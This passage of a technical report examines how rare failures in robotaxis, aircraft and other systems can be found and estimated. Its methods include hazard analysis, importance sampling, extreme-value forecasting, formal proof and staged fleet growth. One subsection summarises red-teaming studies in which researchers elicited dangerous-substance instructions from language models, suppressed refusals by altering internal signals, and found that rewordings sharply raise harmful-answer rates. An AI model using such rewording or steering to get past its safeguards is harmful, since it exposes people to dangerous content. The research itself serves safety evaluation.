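Companies often call such failures edge cases or use similar terms. Waymo attributed the closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances", and it called the November recalls standard steps "as we scale to more complex driving environments" in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. This is partly true, since a rolling police roadblock is unusual and any single car may drive for years before it meets one.

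In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about driverless cars that had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. In the letter, which NHTSA published, he said that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency". That term comes from an international safety standard, ISO 21448, and means a shortcoming in what designers specified or in how well the system performs, rather than a broken part. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the cars had also failed to respond to basic signs of danger such as flares, smoke and traffic cones.

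Part of this disagreement comes from whether exposure is counted per car or across the fleet. Suppose a car meets an emergency scene once every 20,000 miles. If it drives 1,000 miles a week, it will meet one about every five months, so the situation is unusual for that car. A fleet driving two million miles a week will meet 100 every week. The company operating the fleet has to plan for those 100 scenes a week, and the regulator has good reason to hold it to that.

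Koopman defines an edge case by what the training data lacked, regardless of how often it occurs. If developers kept a car away from construction sites during training, high-visibility vests are an edge case for it, however many people wear them. He objects to companies using the term to excuse an embarrassing incident, because a rare event can still kill someone. A near miss also deserves attention, since a larger fleet will repeat it with worse results.

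He accepts that his definition makes every mistake by a self-driving car an edge case, equipment defects aside. The term therefore can't distinguish a situation that the company should have anticipated from one that it couldn't have, which he treats as a separate question. The definition may well fit Waymo's poor recognition of construction zones, which could reflect a lack of training examples. It fits the school-bus fault less well, because Waymo said that the car had usually recognized the bus and begun to stop, and that the fault came from a conflict between two goals.

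For safety, it's more useful to ask whether the company could have listed the situation beforehand. School buses, floods, road works and police officers directing traffic appear in ordinary driving manuals. The company may not have foreseen how its software would fail in each of these situations, but it had good reason to check how the software handled them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A company can also foresee a failure and misjudge how serious it is. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner entered service in May 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Airlines were flying fewer than 400 of the planes at the time.

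Both crashes involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor reported a high angle of attack. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights, the sensor in use gave false high readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

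Boeing's engineers rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor, because certification guidance does not allow one failure to cause a catastrophe. The "major" rating depended on pilots recognizing the problem and correcting it within a few seconds.

Boeing tested that assumption in a simulator, but reproduced only the stabilizer's movement and not the sensor failure that could cause it, as the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in September 2019. On the two flights, a false sensor reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to work out what was wrong among several alarms that the pilots in Boeing's tests did not face.

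After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration used its TARAM method, described earlier, to estimate that leaving the aircraft unchanged would lead to about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years. The agency allowed flights to continue with new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on a correction. The second crash came 132 days after the first. At the estimated average rate for a full fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, the chance of another crash that soon was at most about one in six. The fleet was then less than a tenth of that size, so the chance should have been even smaller. The agency's risk estimate was probably far too low, in part because it assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly.

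Unlike Airbus, which had not identified how the pitch-down on Qantas Flight 72 could happen, Boeing knew how its failure could happen but underestimated the consequences, and two aircraft crashed within 22 months. Longer test flights with working sensors would not have helped Boeing much, but a few simulator sessions with a false sensor reading and all the resulting alarms might have been enough.

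### Can anyone foresee such interactions?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument that some accidents are impossible to foresee. He argued that if a dangerous system is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that defeats its safeguards. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. It is tightly coupled if one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. Adding safeguards may not help, because they make the system more complex. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system. He did not think they were frequent, and he attributed most accidents to simpler failures.

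Nancy Leveson, the engineer who co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25 radiation machine, considers this too pessimistic. With colleagues, she argued in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that Perrow had paid too little attention to ways of designing safety into a system other than adding redundant parts. Her own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), doesn't require anyone to know how likely a failure is. In outline, the analysts do the following:

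1. List the losses to prevent, such as a child's death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car moving past a bus while children cross.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information each controller receives. Remote staff and managers belong in the diagram as well as software.
3. Take each command that a controller can give and ask when it would be unsafe. A command can be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or in force for too short or too long a time.
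4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, including false information and conflicts between goals.
5. Turn the results into requirements for the design.

Applied to a robotaxi's command to stop and stay stopped, the third step produces a short list that covers several of the failures already described:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Recorded case |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not stop when it should | It slows down and drives into flood water | Flood recall |
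| The car stops when it should not | It blocks an ambulance | NHTSA's letter of July 2026 |
| The car stops too early or too late | It stops only after passing the cones | None of the six recalls |
| The car stays stopped for too short or too long a time | It drives off while a bus's lights are flashing, or when an officer is hidden from view | School-bus and police-signal recalls |

Analysts could have written down every entry in the table without any driving data, and none requires unusual imagination. The table is easy to draw up after the events, though, and a team working beforehand would have had hundreds of other entries to consider.

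Perrow and Leveson are partly talking about different things. Perrow's claim is about the exact path to an accident, and the school-bus fault supports him to some extent, because an engineer might not have predicted that a better method of forecasting other vehicles' movements would make a car drive past a school bus. Leveson's method depends less on predicting that path. Once analysts have listed "the car drives off while the bus's lights are flashing" as a hazard, they can require the car to stay stopped, whatever might make it move, and test that requirement after every software change.

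The number of possible paths also depends on how many parts have to interact. If a car's software had 100 separate functions, there would be 4,950 pairs, which a large team could review, and 161,700 groups of three. The school-bus fault involved a pair, and like most of the failures that Kuhn and colleagues counted, it needed only a few conditions. End-to-end learning makes reviewing pairs much harder, because engineers can't easily divide the software into separate functions.

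Perrow's view fits the data unit on Flight 72 better, since nobody could identify what triggered its false values, even afterwards. Yet a filter without the gap would have kept the aircraft level regardless of the trigger. These cases suggest that although engineers often can't foresee why a part will malfunction, they can usually ask what the rest of the system will do if it does.

Leveson's method has limits. A requirement to stay stopped works only if the car detects that the bus's signals are active. According to Waymo, the signals were not visible to the car in Atlanta, and a remote agent gave the car in Austin the wrong answer. The analysis can identify both possibilities, but it doesn't make the camera or the remote agent reliable. It also doesn't rank hazards by frequency, so a company that lists several hundred still has to decide which ones to deal with before release, and it can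 get the priority wrong, as Boeing did with a hazard it had listed.

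## Can simulation, search or proof find rare failures before release?

Hazard analysis lists dangerous situations but doesn't show how often each will lead to a failure. Simulation can help, because engineers can run thousands of copies of a system at once and create dangerous situations without hurting anyone. They can make the simulated conditions as harsh as they like to find failures, but to estimate how often those failures will occur, they also need to know how likely the conditions are in real use. A search that produces a crash every time may have exposed a serious fault, or it may have found a combination of events that no fleet will ever encounter.

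### Making a rare failure common

In plain Monte Carlo simulation, engineers draw situations at random, in the proportions of normal use, and count the failures. For a rare failure, the relative error in the estimated failure rate is typically about 1/√n, where n is the number of failures seen. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, which would require about 100 million runs if the system fails once in a million.

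Importance sampling needs far fewer. The engineers draw situations from a changed distribution in which failures are common, then correct for the change. If P(x) is the probability of situation x in normal use and q(x) is its probability in the simulation, each failure counts with a weight of P(x) ÷ q(x):

estimated failure probability = (sum of P(x) ÷ q(x) over all failed runs) ÷ (number of runs)

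As a hypothetical example, suppose that a delivery drone crashes if its position sensor drops out during a strong gust. Each of these happens independently on one flight in 1,000, so they coincide on one flight in a million. The engineers raise the chance of each to 31.6%, which makes them coincide in 10% of runs. Each crash then has a weight of:

(0.001 × 0.001) ÷ (0.316 × 0.316) ≈ 10⁻⁵

In 900 runs, they can expect 90 crashes:

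90 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 900 = 10⁻⁶

The typical error is √(0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 900)), or 10%. The engineers get the same precision as before with about 110,000 times fewer runs.

### When the drone has a second way of failing

Now suppose that ice on a propeller also makes the drone crash, on three flights in a million, so the true crash rate is four in a million. The engineers have not thought of ice, so it occurs in their simulation only as often as it does in nature, and there is a 99.7% chance that none of the 900 runs includes it. They would then report one crash in a million flights, a quarter of the true rate, with a stated error of about 10%.

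In the unlikely case that ice appears, the estimate is no better. One ice crash in a run with no gust or dropout has a weight of about 2.1, which alone raises the estimate from one in a million to about one in 420. The method is still correct on average over many such studies, but almost every study gives an estimate that is too low. If the simulator can't represent ice, even the average is wrong.

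The weights become more extreme if the changed distribution makes the neglected failure rarer than it is under the original distribution. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that this can cause highly variable estimates or a complete breakdown, even though the simulation produces more failures than before. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when a system has several separate ways of failing.

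### The curse of rarity

Engineers can choose a good distribution by hand for a drone with two known triggers. Choosing one for traffic is much harder because a drive involves many vehicles making many decisions. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) attributes the difficulty to two problems that make each other worse.

One problem is the "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of variables. This affects importance sampling because the weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights of all its steps. If each step raises the average squared weight by 10%, 100 steps raise it by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, and the number of runs needed can grow in proportion. Liu and Feng say this is why earlier methods mostly worked only for simple scenarios.

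Liu and Feng call the other problem the "curse of rarity". Dangerous events are so infrequent that most driving data contain almost no information about them. A developer training a neural network averages over many examples to decide how to adjust it, and ordinary driving adds only random noise to this average. They prove that if only a share ρ of the examples is informative, using all of them makes the variance at least 1/ρ times larger than counting only the informative ones. With one informative example in a million, the developer would need at least a million times as much data for the same precision.

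The proof assumes that informative and ordinary examples are equally noisy, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible early in training. The developer also has to know which examples are informative, and crashes alone are not enough because the network must also learn from near misses. This problem would arise even with only one kind of rare situation, whereas Koopman's heavy tail depends on there being very many.

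Importance splitting is another way to estimate the probability of rare failures. Engineers divide the path to a failure into stages, such as coming within 20 meters of another car, then within 10. They discard runs that don't reach the next stage and continue several separate copies of each run that does. If a crash has six stages and one run in ten passes each, the probability of a crash is 10⁻⁶. Ideally, about 32,000 runs would estimate it to within 10%. But the method relies on partial progress towards failure, which some faults don't show. The generator counter in the Boeing 787 caused no trouble until it overflowed after 248 days, so only an engineer who already suspected the counter would have known to measure it.

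### Training traffic to test a car

The best-known attempt to overcome both curses appeared in *Nature* in 2023. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used a neural network to control the simulated traffic around a self-driving car. The method works roughly as follows:

1. All the surrounding vehicles normally behave as they do in recorded traffic.
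2. At each moment, a safety measure identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and the maneuver that would be most dangerous.
3. The network sets the probability that this vehicle makes the maneuver. Training rewards it for making the final estimate of the crash rate more precise.
4. The training uses only the critical moments and skips the rest, which is what "dense" refers to.
5. Each crash receives a weight according to how likely the same events would be in normal traffic.

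Changing the traffic only at critical moments keeps the weights manageable, because every unchanged step has a weight of exactly 1.

In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 meters on a two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in plain simulation but about 91,000 with the trained traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The lower count excludes the simulations that trained the traffic, although Feng and colleagues reused the same traffic for a second driving program and still needed about 1,000 times fewer drives. For 25-kilometer drives, the reduction was a factor of 940.

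To check the result, the researchers also ran 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic. The car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million drives, compared with 3.21 of every thousand in the trained traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed. But the ordinary runs must have contained only about 37 crashes, which gives a margin of error of about 27% at the study's 90% confidence level, so a smaller bias could have gone undetected.

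Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks, with virtual traffic fed into its software. They needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, and estimated that ordinary testing would need more than 20 million. The reduction of about 100,000 times is a calculation, because nobody could make 20 million drives on a test track to check it.

Finding more failures doesn't necessarily improve the estimate of how often they occur. In one of their experiments, the network selected its own training examples. The number of crashes rose steadily during training, which looked like improvement, but the resulting traffic underestimated the car's crash rate. To estimate the rate correctly, they had to collect the training data with a separate, fixed policy.

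"Unbiased" in this study means that the estimate agrees with simulated normal traffic, not with crashes on real roads. Feng and colleagues mention a scheme that sorts the features of a driving scene into six layers, but their experiments mainly covered two, moving objects and road geometry. The construction sites and flood water behind three of Waymo's recalls belong to layers they mostly left out.

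### Searching for crashes in commercial truck software

Most such methods had been tried only on simple driving programs written for research. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied two of them to the planning software of Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. In the scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

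In adaptive stress testing, a program learns by trial and error which position errors cause a collision, and it is penalized for choosing unlikely ones. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on random errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains the model on those.

| Method | Training runs | Evaluation runs | Collisions in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
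| Plain simulation | None | 2,000 | None |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | About 95% of runs |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 9 |

Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions than the diffusion method, but they all followed a single pattern and resulted from much less probable position errors. The diffusion method's nine collisions were more varied. Four were unavoidable because the truck couldn't have braked hard enough, and the other five resulted from errors by the planning software. A developer would probably learn more from those five than from hundreds of near-identical crashes.

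The search found failures that plain simulation missed, even when the search's 1,000 training runs are counted. This result doesn't show how rare the failures are. By the rule of three, 2,000 runs without a collision only rule out rates above about one in 670. Warner and colleagues used a deliberately pessimistic model of the position errors, based on a limit the sensors must meet instead of measurements from a real truck. That is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but the resulting collision rates can't predict what will happen on the road.

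### A guarantee from an imperfect guide

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, tried to combine a search with a statistical guarantee. One of them works at DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes their method as "find, target, certify":

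1. **Find.** Engineers begin with a set of starting conditions that they believe to be safe. They simulate some of these and fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the outcome of runs they haven't tried. Most new runs go where the surrogate is uncertain and close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. A few go to random places, in case the surrogate has missed something.
2. **Target.** They draw a share α of the test runs from the region where the surrogate predicts failures. The rest come from normal operation.
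3. **Certify.** They weight each failure and calculate an upper limit on the true failure probability, at a chosen level of confidence.

Because some runs always come from normal operation, no weight can exceed 1 ÷ (1 − α). With α at 15%, that limit is 1.18, so a single unexpected failure can't distort the estimate badly, as one did in the ice case.

They tested the method on a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. They estimated its true failure probability at about 1.37% from 100 million plain runs. A million runs with the new method gave an upper limit of 1.38%, while a million plain runs gave 1.43%. The surrogate had missed some failures, so the targeted runs helped less than they might have. In a simpler test with a car's cruise control, the gap between the limit and the true rate shrank about 100-fold when the number of runs grew 100-fold, compared with only about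 tenfold for plain simulation.

A failure probability of 1% is still thousands of times higher than the ones that surface late in a fleet. The formula for the upper limit shows why the method would help less with those. Even if no run fails, the limit can't fall below:

(7 ÷ 3) × ln(2 ÷ β) × (largest weight) ÷ (number of runs − 1)

Here β is the accepted chance of error. At 95% confidence with α at 15%, engineers would need at least 10 million runs to claim a failure probability of one in a million. By the rule of three, 3 million plain runs without a failure would be enough.

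The guarantee requires many runs because it must hold even if the surrogate has missed a way of failing. Only runs from normal operation can reliably reveal such a failure, and there is no way to reduce how many of these are needed. The 900 runs in the drone example were enough only because the engineers assumed they knew every way the drone could crash. That assumed knowledge reduced the number of runs they needed, as the prior does in a Bayesian assessment.

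### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a test

Analysts can use extreme-value theory to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. This branch of statistics describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like, so analysts can predict the worst case in a large sample from the worst cases in a smaller one.

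Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the theory to AI systems that write text. Such a system chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it normally refuses may still have a small probability p of producing a harmful answer. A few requests have a much higher p than the rest and account for much of the risk. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score:

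score = −ln(−ln p)

One method takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line to them against the logarithm of the number of requests. It then extends the line to the number of requests expected after release.

Suppose that the worst request in 100 has a p of 0.01%, or 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 0.1%, or 10⁻³. A straight line in the score means that the exponent shrinks by the same fraction each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Here it shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, so the next values are 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27:

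| Number of requests | Probability of a harmful answer to the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 5% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues forecast up to about three orders of magnitude beyond their tests. In one set of experiments, they tried to get instructions for making dangerous substances from several of Anthropic's Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method.

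Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a key term. The average error in that experiment was only a factor of about 1.5.

When harmful answers are rare, estimating their probability by sampling whole answers from a language model takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They altered a model's internal signals to make it less likely to refuse, collected its answers, and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of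 around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

They also found that harmless-looking rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question to a Llama model, the probability rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700. A developer who tests only one wording of each request could therefore miss most of the risk.

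To forecast the risk from new requests, they measured 30% of a collection of 7,725 reworded questions and predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. They report a close match but don't give a numerical error. This was also an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The predicted group was little more than twice the size of the measured group, and a random split would have put versions of almost every original question in both. The forecast used the measured distribution directly, without extending its tail, so it could not predict a request worse than any already tested.

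These results all concern text, and it is unclear how well the approach would work for machines. A developer can give a language model the same request thousands of times and compute the exact probability of a given sentence, but outside simulation a car is never in quite the same road situation twice. Engineers would have to replace p with a measure such as the closest distance to another vehicle, which would not reveal faults that produce no near misses.

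The line also fails if most failures in the larger sample come from a different kind of situation. Suppose one request in 50,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 2% chance of including one, so the line will almost certainly describe only the other requests. A deployment with 100,000 requests would include two on average. Jones and colleagues assume that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, and say they did not study what happens when users change their behavior.

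### What a proof can rule out

Formal verification, or mathematical proof, covers every input that the model of the system allows, however rarely it occurs. Engineers often choose a property that should always be true, called an invariant, and prove that it is true when the system starts and that no possible step can make it false. This shows that the invariant holds after any number of steps, without testing them all.

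A suitable invariant for the generator counter would be that it never exceeds its maximum. An attempt to prove this fails immediately, because the software keeps adding to the counter while the power is on. The attempt takes no longer if the fault appears after 248 days than if it appears after one second. For the Therac-25, the invariant could be that the beam never reaches X-ray intensity unless the turntable is in the X-ray position. A proof would have to consider every order in which the software's tasks could run, including the one that fast typing produced.

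The A330's filter shows how much a proof depends on its assumptions. Suppose engineers try to prove that a single faulty data unit can never change the angle of attack used by the computers by more than 5 degrees. If their model lets the unit send false values at any time, the proof fails, and the checking software can produce a counterexample with two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. If they assume instead that a unit sends at most one spike per flight, the proof may succeed. Since the manufacturer's list of failures left out frequent spikes, engineers in 1992 might well have made that assumption and formally proved the filter safe with the gap still in it.

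Dietrich and colleagues took a set of speeds and distances from which, according to a simplified model, a following car can always stop in time. The model assumed braking at 8 meters per second squared. When they simulated gentler braking at 3, about 0.8% of the supposedly safe starting conditions ended in a collision. A car traveling at 30 meters per second needs 56 meters to stop at the higher rate and 150 meters at the lower one. The safe set was calculated correctly, but for a car with stronger braking than the simulated one. Engineers could have assumed the weaker braking from the start, but this would have required longer gaps between cars.

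The property being proved can also be wrong. Boeing's MCAS responded to its sensor as its designers intended, so a proof that it followed its specification would not have prevented either crash. The same is true of the rule that made Waymo's cars clear the way for a school bus. A proof is more useful when the property is simple and concerns the outcome, like the requirement to stay stopped for the bus.

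Even that property is hard to prove for a whole car. A turntable's position is easy to express mathematically, but nobody has a mathematical definition of what a school bus looks like to a camera, so a proof would usually have to assume that the software has recognized the bus. Feng and colleagues suggest using formal methods to help pick out critical moments for testing, but note that several major challenges remain before these methods reach their full potential for AI systems.

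### Situations outside the model

Every method in this section covers only the situations its model can represent. A simulation covers the objects, weather and faults its programmers included, an extreme-value forecast covers the kinds of case present in the test, and a proof covers whatever its assumptions allow. DNV says its own method is valid only if the simulator matches the real system well enough and the assumed pattern of use is right.

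A simulator can agree well with everyday data and still be badly wrong about the rare events that cause failures. Suppose a simulator assumes that a sensor's errors follow a normal distribution, but the real errors are spread 10% more widely. Errors larger than one assumed standard deviation in a given direction will be only about 14% more common than predicted, which engineers might overlook. Errors larger than five assumed standard deviations will be almost ten times as common as predicted.

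Better simulation can't reduce the risk from situations that the model leaves out entirely. Suppose engineers have cut the failure rate in all modeled situations to 10⁻⁹ per hour, and unmodeled situations cause failures at 10⁻⁷ per hour. Making the modeled situations ten times safer would lower the total failure rate by less than 1%. By the rule of three, the 10,000-unit fleet would still have to operate for a full year without a failure from an unmodeled situation to show that such failures occur at no more than 10⁻⁷ per hour.

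## What should be shown before release, and how should a fleet grow?

A manufacturer must decide whether to release a system without knowing how often unforeseen situations will make it fail. It can still make a limited claim, start with a small fleet, and use the record from each stage to decide how large the fleet may grow in the next.

### What a safety case can claim

At release, a safety case can responsibly claim that:

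1. The design deals with every hazard the engineers have identified, and analysis, proof or targeted testing supports this for each one.
2. Under stated operating conditions, failures are no more frequent than a stated limit, at a stated level of confidence.
3. If the system meets a situation that nobody foresaw, it will usually detect the problem and limit the harm.

By the rule of three, 100,000 test hours without a failure are evidence only that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000 hours. At that limit, the earlier example's fleet of 10,000 units would have about 900 failures in its first year, and a fleet of 10 would have about one. The same evidence can therefore justify a small release but not a large one.

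The risks from separate hazards also add up. If engineers reduce each of 100 hazards to one failure in 100 million hours, the whole system fails about once in a million hours, or 30 times a year in the larger fleet. Koopman and Widen point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, does not explicitly require calculating this total. Manufacturers tend to assess each hazard separately and consider the car safe if no single risk is unreasonable. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding the risks together.

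The standards also differ on hazards that nobody has identified. Under ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, developers are meant to keep reducing the number of unknown dangerous situations until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. The standard allows for improvements after release but assumes that the car is acceptably safe by then. Koopman and Widen doubt that a car facing a heavy tail of rare hazards can always reach that level before release.

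UL 4600 allows for a safety case that may still be quite uncertain at release, but requires developers to track safety performance indicators in service and use field reports to find and reduce new risks. This approach is more realistic for failures that surface late, but it works only if the developer acts on what the indicators show.

### How large the next stage can be

Suppose a fleet has run for 1 million hours without a particular failure. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then 3 per million hours. The table compares what would happen next at that rate and at a rate of 1 per 10 million hours.

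| Length of the next stage | Expected failures at the upper limit | Expected failures for the better system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million hours | 3 | 0.1 |
| 10 million hours | 30 | 1 |
| 30 million hours | 90 | 3 |

Either system could have produced the clean record, although the worse one had only a 5% chance of doing so. A cautious manufacturer uses the figures in the middle column for planning.

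How many failures the manufacturer can accept depends on the harm they do. If it can accept three per stage, as it might when a failure stops a warehouse robot, each stage can be as long as all earlier operation combined. Five stages would then take the fleet from 1 million hours to 32 million. If it accepts only an expected 0.3 failures per stage, each stage can add only a tenth to the total hours, and passing 30 million would take 36 stages. For failures that kill people, even 0.3 may be too many, so the manufacturer has to justify growth mainly with other evidence.

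These figures also hold only if the manufacturer hears about every failure. If operators report one in five, 1 million hours without a report support an upper limit no lower than 15 failures per million hours. Conditions during the past hours must also resemble those of the next stage.

### Building confidence from safe operation

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much longer a fleet can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds an accepted level. They call this the confidence horizon and express it as a multiple, k, of past operation.

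The rule of three leaves out what engineers knew before release. Bishop and colleagues represent that knowledge as a single number, the prior confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. For a system that does have such a fault, they assume the failure rate that gives the most pessimistic prediction. That rate is neither very high nor very low, because a very unreliable system would already have failed and an extremely reliable one would probably survive the next stage.

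Suppose that the prior confidence is 82% and that the next stage is as long as all past operation:

1. The worst-case faulty system had a 47.5% chance of getting this far without a mishap.
2. The clean record therefore reduces the chance that the system is faulty from 18% to (0.18 × 0.475) ÷ (0.82 + 0.18 × 0.475), or about 9.4%.
3. If the system is faulty, it has a 52.5% chance of a mishap in the next stage. The overall chance is 0.094 × 0.525, or about 5%.

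The manufacturer can therefore be 95% confident that the next stage will have no mishap. Without prior knowledge, it could be only 50% confident from the same record.

A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If units enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the horizon in calendar time is only √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the period since production began. This table gives the horizon for 95% confidence after one year without a mishap:

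| Prior confidence | k | Horizon for a fixed fleet | Horizon for a steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 2.4 months | 1.1 months |
| 82% | 1 | 1 year | 5 months |
| 92% | 5 | 5 years | 1 year 5 months |
| 93% | 10 | 10 years | 2 years 4 months |

A sudden rise in production shortens the horizon. In one example, the horizon reaches 7.2 years after five years of steady production. If production then increases fourfold, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and takes about three more mishap-free years to recover.

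Bishop and colleagues also work through an early road trial. With 80% prior confidence and a required 90% chance of no mishap, k is 3. One car runs for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. These stages total 13 car-months, which supports another 39, or just over four months for the nine cars. The 10% risk applies to each stage separately, so if the manufacturer keeps going, the total chance of a mishap could approach 20%, the prior probability that the system is faulty.

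The method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes and that mishaps are independent. These assumptions may be reasonable for a self-driving truck in a mine. On public roads, Bishop and colleagues expect the method to be useful only early on and between upgrades.

A single mishap also destroys the confidence, because it proves that the system has a fault. Yet even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have a mishap. If the target is one mishap in 100 million miles, a fleet that exactly meets it has about a 10% chance of a mishap in the first 10 million miles and a 50% chance by 70 million.

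*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows how confidence could recover after a mistake in a simpler case. It considers a monitor, software that approves or overrides a car's planned movements, without assuming that it might be perfect. If the goal is at most one wrong decision in 10,000 and the first mistake follows a very long run of correct decisions, about 10,000 further correct decisions restore the earlier confidence.

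In *SCSC Talk* (2022), Koopman argues that basing growth on mileage in this way exposes the public to undue risk, even when it starts from a belief that the system is probably perfect. He would make each expansion depend on the safety case instead. His objection is strongest for the first stage, when a crash may be the first sign that the prior confidence was misplaced. The two approaches are compatible, since the safety case can supply the prior confidence. But Bishop and colleagues treat how much confidence good development and testing should give as a separate problem, and the horizon depends heavily on that confidence.

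### When the software changes

An update breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, the changed program counts as new, because a bad repair could make it worse by any amount.

This rule makes a low failure rate slow to demonstrate. Suppose the 10,000-unit fleet has run for 10 million hours without a failure, which supports a limit of 0.3 failures per million hours. After an update, the fleet would need four months without a failure to support the same limit again. A manufacturer that updated its software every month could never show a rate below 1.2 per million hours, however good the software was.

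Leaving a known fault in place has a cost too, because it can go on causing failures in every unit. A wireless update can repair the whole fleet overnight. Suppose that a fault causes three failures a year and that the repair has a 5% chance of introducing a new one. On average the repair is still worthwhile, unless the new fault would cause more than 60 failures in its first year:

3 ÷ 0.05 = 60

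Trying the update on a few units first makes such a bad result less likely, and so does being able to return to the old version.

Several industries already allow evidence about an old system to support a new one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified process for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and French railway law requires a change to leave the system at least as safe as before. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) groups such claims with "proven in use" arguments.

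These arguments need very strong evidence that the new version is no worse. Suppose that the old version fails on one demand in 10,000 and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is at least as good. By the formula that Littlewood and colleagues derive, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new version is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001) × 0.99 ≈ 1%

This is about 100 times the old figure, because the assessor has no limit on how bad the new version might be in the remaining 1% of cases. Some fresh testing is therefore essential, and even a short test would rule out a program that fails every time.

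Being certain that the new version is better doesn't justify reusing the old assessment unchanged. Suppose the old version was equally likely to have no fault or to have one that caused a failure on one demand in ten. If the fault was there, the update reduced its failure rate to one demand in 1,000. The new version then runs for 1,000 demands without a failure.

The update has made the fault less dangerous but harder to rule out by testing. A program that fails on one demand in 1,000 has a 37% chance of surviving the tests, so there is still about a 27% chance that the fault is present. An assessor who used the old figures would wrongly conclude that the program almost certainly has no fault, because a program that fails on one demand in ten would not have survived.

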